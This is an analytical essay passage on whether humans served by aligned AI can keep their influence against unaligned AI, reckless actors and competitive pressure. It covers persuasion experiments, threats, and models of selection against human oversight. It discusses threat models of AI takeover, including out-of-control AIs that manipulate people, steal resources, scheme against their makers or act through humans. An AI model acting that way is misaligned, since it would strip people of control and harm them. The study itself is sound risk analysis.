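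Thoughtlessness isn't always an advantage, however. Markets favour accurate beliefs, and people who refuse to think about facts tend to get them wrong. Blume and Easley's result for learners is more mixed. All else being equal, markets select for people who learn from evidence by the rules of probability and who did not rule out the truth at the start. Among these learners, markets favour those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because someone who keeps more possibilities open takes longer to learn. With the same preferences as before, each extra unknown divides a learner's odds by roughly the square root of the number of periods that have passed, so the odds fall about tenfold over the first 100 periods and another tenfold over the next 9,900. An open mind is therefore a disadvantage, but the gap in growth rates it causes shrinks towards zero.

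### Locusts

Carlsmith thinks the hardest case is an actor that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as it can, which he calls a locust. A locust arriving at a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wants paperclips would rather not waste its materials, because at some point it has to stop expanding and make paperclips.

The two players who burned parts of a galaxy to win another would both gain from an agreement to stop. A locust has no reason to sign one, because it wants the burning. Carlsmith has the same worry about arms races, which locusts would be happy to continue forever.

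Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run future, had considered much the same contest on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe from neighbouring places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using the resources they had taken.

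The fastest way to spread would probably be self-replicating probes, which land, build copies of themselves and send them onwards. These need engines, factories and enormous stores of technical information. Adding an instruction to create good lives at the end might enlarge that store by a billionth, and Shulman estimated that it could slow the probe by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller difference than collisions with meteorites would make.

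A gap of a trillionth doesn't have time to matter, because the race has an end. The universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a few billion light-years are receding too fast for anyone to reach. In an infinite universe without that limit, even this gap would eventually become too large, as any recurring disadvantage does.

With Carlsmith's 1% difference in speed, by contrast, the slower probe falls 100 million light-years behind over the same distance. Carlsmith and Shulman disagree more about how much speed a civilisation could gain by wasting resources than about the disadvantage of carrying good values. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources early on too, whenever doing so gained them more than it used up. As the reachable universe filled, burning would gain less, and they could stop while the Locusts continued. On that reasoning, the Locusts' extra burning always uses up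 more than it gains them. It can still take galaxies from the Eudaimonians, though Shulman didn't estimate how many.

A commenter, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, agreed with Shulman, provided the Eudaimonians had a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. He also thought probes could resist drift much better than animals, because computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors. This second argument is convincing for a probe that copies a fixed design, but less so for one that has to redesign itself to keep up with its rivals, because comparing copies can't establish whether a new design will follow the old instructions in the same way.

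Shulman's argument also depends on the two sides starting at the same time. Someone who commented on Carlsmith's talk worried that a race to launch probes would penalise people who wanted to reflect first. The penalty could be severe for rivals on the same planet, because if two probes travel at the same speed, the one that leaves a year earlier reaches every star a year earlier. Shulman's proposal partly addresses this, since the probes could carry instructions to obey later orders. People could then launch at once and decide afterwards how to use the galaxies, but they would have to be very sure that the probes would obey.

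### Holding on to what one has

None of this helps the Eudaimonians if Locusts can take their galaxies later. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily hold them against others. Doing nothing about Locusts would then lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This estimate assumes that Locusts take nearly everything if attackers have the advantage and nearly nothing if they don't, and the 80% is a personal guess.

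Physics gives the guess some support. An analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invading ship has to slow down when it arrives. It can't count on finding equipment there to stop it, so it must carry its own braking fuel and accelerate that fuel as well. If a rocket needs ten tonnes at launch to bring one tonne up to speed, it needs a hundred to also stop that tonne at the other end.

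However, a missile doesn't have to stop, so the argument is stronger for defending galaxies against capture than against destruction. *Colder Wars*, an essay on nuclear deterrence and space, argues that mutual deterrence won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Some commenters on the talk added that the most efficient large structures might be easy to hit. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate also thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself that would destroy everything it reached. That commenter's definition of defence excludes vacuum decay because nobody gains resources from it, which is a large omission for people who live in the galaxy.

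Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, was surprised at how confident people are that defence would win. Shulman acknowledged that the need for defence might rule out very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers could do more with the same energy. A civilisation under threat could still use its resources quickly and would lose only the benefit of waiting.

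These arguments depend mostly on distance, but Alder's depot is just down the road from Birch's. If defence between galaxies takes few resources, people who reach the stars with good values may be able to keep what they find. They would first have to get through a period on Earth in which rivals can undercut, outbid and outvote them, and Shulman's calculation doesn't cover that period.

### Parity with less scrupulous actors

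Principals could try to meet bar (c) by becoming less scrupulous, but matching a reckless rival would mean accepting a risk of extinction, and matching a locust would mean burning the galaxies they had hoped to fill.

Requiring parity with every possible rival is also too demanding. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to pick whichever value system does best against good ones, and says it would be very surprising if no value system had an advantage. The search that produces real competitors may never produce a locust. It makes sense to judge a solution first by cases that don't depend on such an unlikely rival, such as an impatient majority facing a patient AI or an honest firm facing a dishonest one.

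Loyal AI can reduce some of these losses. It can manage a fund that its principals have agreed not to touch, explain how much less they will have in a century if they spend more this year, or hold resources until they have made up their minds. The remaining losses come from things the principals would still refuse to do, or still want to spend money on, after they understood what they would lose. People can reduce these losses only by changing how much rivals gain from having different values and limits.

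Besides suppressing the unscrupulous, Christiano suggests taxing savers. In the example with a 10% return, a state could take nine tenths of everyone's investment income and give the money to people to spend. If people reinvested what was left, they could live as well as before, and their resources and the AI's would both grow by 1% a year. The tax would fall just as heavily on people saving for their grandchildren. The state would also have to impose it early, because after 54 years without it the AI would own half of everything and could use its wealth to oppose it.

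## Failures that come from attacks, persuasion and bargaining

A rival that can threaten people or change their minds doesn't have to outgrow them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips needs only its hardware and that goal, but an aligned AI also needs its principals, because it works for them and they decide what it should do next. If Alder's owners die in an epidemic, their manager can no longer ask them what they wanted the money for. Carlsmith counts this among the possible handicaps of good values, since agents with those values may have to protect frail human bodies when their competitors don't.

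### Threats to human bodies

People need air and food, so an unaligned AI could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. Humans can't make the same threat in return, because a plague doesn't harm machines. Christiano calls this problem human fragility. People also need time to work out what they want in the long run and explain it to their AI.

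The best reply to the worry about human fragility is that machines are fragile too. They depend on complex infrastructure, and Christiano leaves open whether that is a greater liability than our dependence on ecosystems. He does not quantify the danger. As an extreme measure, people could go into cold storage and have their AI revive them later. He thinks this would work but would make most people very unhappy, and that it almost certainly won't be necessary. Nobody could correct the AI while they were frozen.

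A surprise attack is harder to counter. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined a duel between two equally quick cowboys, one of whom plans to copy the other's strategy. The other's strategy is to shoot first, so the copier learns it too late to use it. The commenter thought that with present technology, a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of destroying everyone else if it stayed hidden until it was ready. As another participant replied, strategy-stealing doesn't mean copying an opponent's moves, so the majority could in principle attack first too. But it would need to know that the group existed and where to find it, whereas the group always knows where to find the majority.

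### Attack and defence

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like a human brain, argues in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that out-of-control AIs would have many advantages over well-behaved ones. In a passage that Max Ra quoted in a comment, Byrnes says they could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also would not need to coordinate many different people. Byrnes returned to the subject in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which Seth Herd recommended in a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* for its treatment of nuclear weapons. Herd considers these weapons the biggest risk.

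Alignment is partly why defenders have to obey the law. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* explains that an aligned AI answers to people or companies that courts can hold liable. Those people or companies might therefore forbid it from stopping a dangerous rival if that meant, for example, breaking into another company's data centre. If the AI broke in anyway, the public might turn against it.

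Most replies to this kind of argument concern whether attack is easier than defence. One participant in the online debate saw no reason why fast growth should help attackers more than defenders, who can also use AI to multiply their factories. An opponent replied that the worst actors would start first, because better people would hesitate to turn the moon into an arms factory, let alone the Earth. Another participant thought that people could hold off unaligned AIs if they were strong enough relative to them, as the United States is relative to North Korea but not to Russia. Even so, defence against some technologies might take more resources or intelligence than a civilisation has.

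Biology gives some support to the pessimists. In a 2025 report, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND identified five broad asymmetries between attack and defence, four of which favour the attacker. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute vaccines. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or invent another, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can also keep trying after repeated failures. The defenders' one advantage is better access to money, equipment and knowledge, which Turner warns could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

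Strategy-stealing depends heavily on how much defence costs relative to attack. If people have 99 times an attacker's resources, they can afford to counter everything it does as long as each dollar of attack takes less than $99 to counter. On Turner's figures, it takes over $1,000. However, defenders don't have to pay separately for every attack. Turner recommends defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as disinfecting air and surfaces.

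Defenders can also make attacks harder to prepare. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher named Guerra proposes tiers of access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists get the datasets that are easiest to misuse. These restrictions could slow research. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* compared the two approaches to armouring the sheep and hunting the wolves. The commenter preferred armour where it works, but pointed out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone isn't feasible.

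*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* says the most important misconception in the field is that there is an offence-defence balance. A single balance for all technologies would be surprising, since even within biology the five asymmetries don't all point the same way. But Byrnes's argument doesn't require attack to be easier in general, because an attacker can choose the technology, and one badly defended field may be enough.

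### The threat to destroy everything

A weapon can also gain its owner influence without being used. In Christiano's example, agents with one set of values own 99% of the world and agents with another set own 1%. The second group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half.

Suppose the majority cares only about its expected share. If it concedes, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% unless the minority carries out the threat, which happens with probability *p*. Refusing is therefore better when

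99(1 − *p*) > 50

This holds for any *p* below 49/99 (about 49.5%), so a majority that thinks the minority is probably bluffing should refuse.

Smaller demands are harder to refuse. If the minority asks for a total share of *d* per cent, conceding leaves the majority with 100 − *d* per cent, so the majority does better by refusing only when *p* is below (*d* − 1)/99.

| Total share the minority demands | Refusing is better if *p* is below |
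|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 49.5% |
| 90% | 89.9% |

People may also value survival more than this calculation allows. If they consider living with half the world's resources 90% as good as living with nearly all of them, they should refuse a demand for half only when *p* is below 10%.

The majority can't copy this strategy, and Taylor's theorem doesn't help here because these players can destroy the prize. Suppose the majority divides into 99 groups, as in Taylor's argument, and each also threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. With the original minority, a hundred groups are then demanding half the world each, and at most two can get it. If the majority instead makes a single threat, demanding half of the minority's 1%, it stakes 99% of the world to gain 0.5%. Even if it were certain to carry out the threat, making it would be worthwhile only if the minority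 gave in more than 99.5% of the time. For the minority, which stakes 1% to gain 49%, the threshold is just 2%.

If the majority is known never to give in, a minority that cares about its own share gains nothing by making a threat and can only lose by carrying one out. Suppose one minority in ten would threaten such a majority anyway, and half of those would carry out the threat. The majority then expects to keep 95% of its 99%, or about 94%, compared with 50% if it were known to give in. But the policy has to be very convincing, because a minority committed to its threat will still find it worth making if it expects the majority to give in more than one time in fifty. A bluffer would make the threat at even lower odds.

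Giving in to a threat also encourages others to make threats. If the majority gave each new threatener a twentieth of what it had left, its share would fall from 99% to about 48% after fourteen threats.

Deterrence fails against people who don't mind destruction. Christiano agreed with a commenter that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and he compared this to the problems of recklessness and fragility. Refusing their demands doesn't discourage them, so the majority has to keep them from getting a destructive weapon. Christiano has no strong view on how serious bargaining problems are overall, but he could imagine them being a big deal.

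A commenter also suggested a stranger way to win a negotiation. One AI looks for a statement that, if true, would make it likely to win a future war, and that another AI can't ask its human about. It adopts a strong belief in the statement, waits for the other AI to copy that belief, then offers a deal that greatly favours itself. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but answered that an aligned AI wouldn't literally copy its rival. That seems right, since an AI that forms its own beliefs avoids this trap, though it could still face an opponent that sincerely expects to win.

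### Changing the principal's mind

An AI that defers to a person will change what it does when that person's wishes change. Suppose Alder's owners have no intention of selling their best routes, and their manager is loyal and impossible to hack. Birch's manager can still write to the owners, and if it persuades them that the routes are worthless, Alder's manager will sell.

Christiano thinks persuasion is easier to defend against than physical attack, because people can refuse to talk to anyone they don't trust except under carefully controlled conditions. But he thinks it could also be worse, because people give up far less by isolating themselves from a virus than by cutting themselves off from other people. He doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is.

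Researchers now have good evidence on how persuasive AI is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI without being told which, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

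The researchers gave the humans considerable help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the proposals they expected to argue best, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The AI side had six models from four companies.

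| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human was reliably better than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 afterwards. They learned to make more factual claims, but their own improvement of about one point could have been chance.

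People couldn't copy the strategy even after seeing it, apparently because they wrote too slowly. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well across both humans and AI.

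In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to canvassers who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

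These results are worrying for a principal with a loyal AI, but the situation isn't hopeless. An owner might make an irreversible decision after a persuasive conversation, before the effect fades. A waiting period would help, as would requiring unfamiliar AIs to write short messages slowly. That requirement would cancel the AI's advantage over a good debater, though a good debater can still change people's minds. The experiments also used strangers and relatively low stakes, so business owners deciding whether to sell might be much harder to persuade, especially if their own AI could check each claim.

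### When some values are easier to sell

Persuasion also affects strategy-stealing if some values are easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that people might find it easier to accept "maximize the complexity of the universe" than something subtle and hard to summarise. Followers of the simple creed could then recruit faster, and others couldn't copy them without giving up their own values. He considers this more important than either kind of fragility, because it matters even before AI is powerful.

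A simple model shows how this problem differs from a general increase in persuasive power. Let *s* be the simple creed's share of influence. Suppose its followers win influence from everyone else at a rate *a* × *s*(1 − *s*), and everyone else wins it back at a rate *b* × *s*(1 − *s*). If *a* equals *b*, the gains cancel and the shares stay constant, however persuasive both sides become. If *a* is greater than *b*, the difference has exactly the same effect as a growth gap.

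With *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.03, a creed that starts with 1% of influence reaches half in about 230 years. If AI makes both sides three times as persuasive, the gap between *a* and *b* also triples, and the creed reaches half in 77 years. Equal access to persuasive AI therefore doesn't favour any values by itself, but it speeds up the spread of values that are already more persuasive.

The results from Hackenburg and colleagues show that the AI gives its users more power, but they provide little evidence about the difference between *a* and *b*. The AI did better than humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, but persuaders argued for only one side of each, and the debaters had picked proposals that suited them. A direct test would have equally good AIs argue for opposing values and compare how many people each converts. Earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggest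 that persuasion can work in both directions, since AI has talked some people out of conspiracy theories and others into them.

Their results do suggest that less scrupulous actors have an advantage. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. If the number of claims matters most, someone willing to invent them can always produce more. Accurate claims might still prove more persuasive over months or years, when people can check what they heard, but accuracy helped very little in these conversations.

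Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could bias such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would make it harder to spread values those companies disliked, even if everyone paid the same price for the same models. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents.

Christiano has only a partial reply to this problem. He doesn't want to stop good arguments from changing people's minds, and if people adopt a creed after careful thought, its success may not be a loss. But he wouldn't be reassured by a convincing argument found through brute-force search of everything an AI could say. Such a search would find whatever persuades people, and there is no reason to expect that they would endorse it on reflection.

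### Deals between simple values

Values that are easy to state may also be easier to combine. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could agree to build a single successor that values both equally, then give it all their resources. Two human families who want to flourish can't state their values so exactly, so they would probably have to set up a joint company and argue for years over how to run it. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with emphasising this problem, worries that a coalition of unaligned AIs could become very efficient while humans failed to form 99 coalitions to match it.

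He doesn't expect this to be a big problem, though. The harm can't exceed what a large coalition gains by being efficient, and people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to cooperate. For example, shareholders who disagree about almost everything can still all want the company to make money.

Dai was less sure that coordination would be easy and cited Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. Aligned AIs could help by drafting contracts and checking that people keep them. They can't help much if the principals disagree about what they want from the deal, a question that the paperclip and staple AIs can settle easily.

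Christiano also considers the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations whose results matter elsewhere, but he sees no obvious reason why this would break strategy-stealing and doesn't think about it much.

### Change from one generation to the next

Christiano thinks the clearest historical reason strategy-stealing has failed is that children don't want what their parents wanted. A sixteenth-century nobleman with specific wishes for the future could gather land and money, but he had no good way to make his descendants use them as he intended. An AI that wants paperclips and can keep that goal unchanged doesn't have this problem, because it can save resources for a thousand years and still use them to make paperclips.

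Christiano nevertheless worries about this perhaps ten times less than about other kinds of value drift. Our own values exist because earlier generations gave way to us, so he thinks we should be willing to do the same for the next. If the nobleman believed that later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted, he only had to make sure that civilisation did nothing rash in the meantime. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover between generations optional.

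His argument is strongest when values change because people grow up and think for themselves. It is weaker if genetic engineering substantially changes what people want, which concerns him more, especially if AI develops slowly. It is weaker still if an AI persuades the young to adopt its goals, because there is then less reason to hope that they know better than their elders.

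## How competition selects against a costly alignment solution

Values can also lose influence without anyone changing their mind. If firms that keep to a principle shrink while firms that ignore it grow, the principle governs less and less of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this when they argue that people could gradually lose influence. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how fast things spread, and Dan Hendrycks had earlier argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems would eventually meet these conditions. Developers already copy and slightly modify the models that sell, and retire those that don't.

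### A firm with one person in it

A participant in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. The first pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers. The second spends it all on ten AI workers. If every worker produces the same amount, a worker's output costs about $1,667 at the first firm, 67% more than the $1,000 it costs at the second. The participant expected investors to prefer the second firm, which could then cut its prices, take the first firm's customers and spend the proceeds on more AI workers until the first firm went bankrupt. This could happen even if all the AI workers were perfectly aligned.

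At these prices, the person has to produce as much value as five AI workers to justify the salary, or ten if the price of AI halves.

The example doesn't specify what the person does. If they do ordinary work, the firm can dismiss them and its owners will still be in charge. If they keep the AI workers under human control, dismissing them removes that control. But a large firm can easily afford one supervisor. With $1 million a month, the first firm could employ the person and 995 AI workers against its competitor's 1,000, and its costs per unit would be only 0.4% higher.

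The time people take to decide is harder to spread over a larger firm, because a firm with a thousand AI workers still has to wait as long as a smaller one for people to meet. One of the paper's defenders argued that when AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, taking hours or weeks for people to reach a thoughtful decision will be "organizational suicide".

Owners under this pressure can keep their restraint and lose customers, or they can give it up. Restrained firms' share of influence falls much faster when owners give up restraint. If restrained firms start with 99% of all influence and their growth rate is 0.05 a year lower than that of other firms, they keep their majority for about 92 years, because the other firms start so small. If instead all firms grow equally fast, but one in twenty of the remaining restrained firms drops its restraint each year, the majority is gone in a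 little over 13 years. This can happen without any bankruptcies, because owners who see bankruptcy coming can copy firms that seem likely to avoid it.

Institutions are third on Christiano's list of ways strategy-stealing could fail. An institution can probably give up a principle more easily than a person can. Alder's owners might never hide a brake fault themselves, but if their company were a thousand times larger, they would set a cost target for each depot and replace the managers who missed it. After a few rounds, most of the remaining managers, whether people or AI systems, would be meeting the target in ways the owners had never asked about.

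### One payment or many

The same discussion contains a long argument about how much of a competitive disadvantage human control would be, apparently between David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Krueger asked readers to imagine two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, each with its humans in charge at the start. The humans in A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing, but with a guarantee that they stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power.

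The argument depends heavily on the rule that only one team survives, which makes a tiny difference in power as bad for B as an enormous one. Greenblatt accepted the model as roughly reasonable but asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would keep losing power relative to A or lose some only once.

He then proposed a different version with two AI companies. Company A just wants AI systems descended from its own to have power, while company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. B starts with a random lead of −3 to +3 months, so that a small difference doesn't decide everything.

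Greenblatt argued that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in exactly the same way as A's. It only has to let its humans decide how to use the resources in the long run and devote a tiny fraction of them to keeping those humans alive, so B wins nearly half the time.

If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposed that B spends a month on this and that the work has a 50% chance of success. The month's delay turns B's lead into something between −4 and +2 months, so B is ahead in two sixths of cases. Its chance of getting the outcome it wants is

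2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

compared with 1/2 when alignment is free. The delay alone reduces B's chance from 1/2 to 1/3, and the risk that the work fails then halves it. In this example, B would gain more from a method that was certain to work than from one that took no time but still failed half the time.

Greenblatt thought he and Krueger disagreed mainly because Krueger expected a perpetual alignment tax, while he thought a one-time tax could be enough. His race can illustrate the difference if we suppose that B loses a month with every generation of AI instead of only once, and ignore the risk that the alignment work fails.

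| Generations of AI so far | B's chance of being ahead if the initial lead is within 3 months | if it is within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 46% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 38% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

B stays in the row for one generation if it takes the penalty only once. If it takes the penalty every time, even a wide spread of initial leads only delays the row of zeros.

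Greenblatt expected that B could leave later alignment work to AI systems, because the month's work might produce systems that actively try to keep humans in power and to align their successors better than people could. These systems might still fail to align a successor, but he counted that risk as another one-time loss. Krueger was more interested in the case where alignment is only partly solved, which he considered much more realistic. Developers could then trade safety for performance, and he expected that they still could after alignment was solved, because checking would take resources.

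Much therefore depends on who checks each new AI. If B's humans trust their AI to check its successors, the work can speed up as the AI does, and Greenblatt's one-time tax is plausible. If they insist on checking each generation themselves, they incur the tax again each time, however good the AI is. Neither Greenblatt nor Krueger offered evidence about which would happen.

They also disagreed about whether self-interest would protect people. Krueger expected power to go to leaders who care most about their immediate survival, and who feel powerful even as they hand more of their decisions to AI. Greenblatt answered that such people have a selfish reason to avoid any arrangement that would take away their power, and can act on it without coordinating with anyone. Shareholders and board members, for example, can vote to keep control. He cared about who ultimately gets to spend the profits,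 so he didn't object to AI making the decisions. He conceded that people seeking power could in principle harm each other so much that they all ended up with almost none, but he saw no very plausible way for this to happen.

Keeping people alive also has a cost, which depends on how well they live. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of the world's present output, and expected this fraction to fall as AI grew the economy. The participant who had described the two firms called food a pretty low bar, because letting people live as comfortably as they do today would take something like all of today's output.

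He also asked whether a nation that supports its citizens would lose to one that pursues only power. Suppose two equally rich nations reinvest everything they don't spend on people, and one of them spends nothing on people. If the other always spends 1% of its output on them, its economy falls to half the size of its rival's after the rival's has doubled a hundred times. If it always spends half, this takes two doublings. As with household spending, the gap in growth rates would close if support levelled off while the economy grew.

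### Power for a few people

Even if competition removes most people from control, somebody may keep it. Another commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, agreed that society's attention to human interests depends partly on human labour, but expected the result to be power concentrated in a few humans, or an ordinary takeover by misaligned AI. He thought that three features of the present world would probably last:

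- Developers can easily prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements by their AI systems if they want to.
- No powerful society gives very productive AI systems strong property rights before people are fairly confident that those systems are aligned.
- No government is in a war so desperate that risking humanity's destruction looks like a good idea.

He was least sure about honesty. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against its makers, and perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie blatantly without scheming, even if developers made some effort to prevent it. Together, these estimates give the first condition about a 72% chance of holding.

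If all three hold, Roger argued, the owners of capital will still be human, will know what their AI systems are doing, and will be able to give them other work. He asked for a plausible story that ends with AI systems colonising the stars for purposes no human shares while the remaining humans starve. He couldn't see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power in such a story, or why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods.

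One of the paper's authors replied that he mostly agreed about the three conditions, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them fully breaking down. Unethical businesses do much of their harm through ruthless optimisation, without outright lies. AI systems could lack legal rights and still make most decisions in practice, and he expected this condition to start failing first. (Another participant added that an AI without property rights could operate through a willing human with a bank account.) The author also noted that many shareholders know little about what their companies do. If a chief executive discovers that the company is doing something harmful to stay competitive, and its rivals are doing the same, closing one department won't end the harm.

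Roger answered that today's shareholders know little about their companies and still receive most of the benefits, which is why people are happy to buy shares. This is a good point about owners, but the paper is more convincing about the harm that companies do to everyone else, which can get worse without any shareholder losing money. Greenblatt similarly argued only that some humans would keep control, and that they could cheaply support everyone else if they chose to. He added that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

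Jobless drivers might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise against AI as well as for it, so the trend could stop or reverse. He also notes that people respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Similarly, voters who expect to lose their influence to AI may act while they still have it, but a company that expects its rivals to drop human oversight has a reason to drop its own first.

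### When selection favours a costly alignment

The argument so far assumes that restraint brings only disadvantages. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when it would also bring an advantage. They model lineages, which are families of AI systems that share the same trained parameters and infrastructure. Because of this sharing, a single failure can hit every system in a lineage at once. In each cycle of training and deployment, a system can either put all its earnings into making more copies of itself or provide a service to people, which costs it a fraction *c* of those earnings. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned, whatever the system's motives.

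With probability *p*, something goes wrong in a given cycle and the lineage needs restoring. People would like to restore the systems that helped them, and they judge correctly which ones did with probability *s*. Each system they choose to restore leaves *H* copies. Every system also leaves *A* copies through repairs that the lineage makes for itself. In a normal cycle, a system that doesn't help people leaves *m* copies. If a fraction *f* of the lineage's systems behave in the aligned way, its average growth rate per cycle is

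*p* ln[(1 − *s*)*H* + *A* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*H*] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

The first term covers failures and the second covers normal cycles. Alignment works like insurance, because raising *f* improves recovery after a failure but slows growth the rest of the time.

Suppose people never misjudge a system and the lineage can't repair itself, so that *s* = 1 and *A* = 0. A lineage that never helps anyone then dies out at the first failure. Increasing *f* raises the first term at the rate *p*/*f* and lowers the second at the rate (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*). The two rates are equal when *f* = *p*/*c*, which is the value selection favours. If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping people costs 10% of earnings, selection favours lineages in which a fifth of the systems help.

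Mistakes by people and self-repair by the AI both reduce this fraction. In general, selection favours

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. The second term is there because some systems get restored without having helped anybody, and the third because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people. With the same *p* and *c* as before, the formula gives the following.

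| How often people judge correctly | Self-repair as a fraction of human restoration | Aligned systems that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

For any alignment to survive, people have to judge correctly more than about 85.5% of the time, even if the AI depends on them completely. Even if they never make a mistake, no alignment survives once the AI lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can.

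Rewards in normal times can do much more to favour alignment than restoration can. If people give each system they approve of an extra fraction *B* of its normal earnings, selection favours full alignment whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of just over 11% is enough. The reward has to go to the systems that earned it. If aligned AI makes people richer and they buy more AI of every kind, unhelpful lineages gain as much as helpful ones without bearing the cost of alignment.

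Lo and Zhao find several ways the arrangement could fail. A lineage could invest in repairing itself instead of helping people. Once self-repair takes fewer resources as a way to survive a failure, selection abruptly favours it and alignment falls to zero. The AI population could also grow so large that people can restore only a small part of it. Or people may stop judging carefully, because careful judgement takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Similarly, a customer who pays to find out which haulage firm maintains its brakes also makes the roads safer for customers who just hired the cheapest. In the model, careful people can persist only if they keep some of the benefit for themselves and enough others are careful too.

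Some alignment might survive competition but be too little to keep humans alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that other AI activity harms it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If the help and the harm are equally strong per system and eventually outweigh all other effects, humans need at least half of AI activity to be aligned, but the best case in the table is a fifth. The human population then declines to zero if the AI population can outgrow it without human help. An AI population that can't repair itself at all doesn't drive humans to extinction in this model, because it shrinks when they do.

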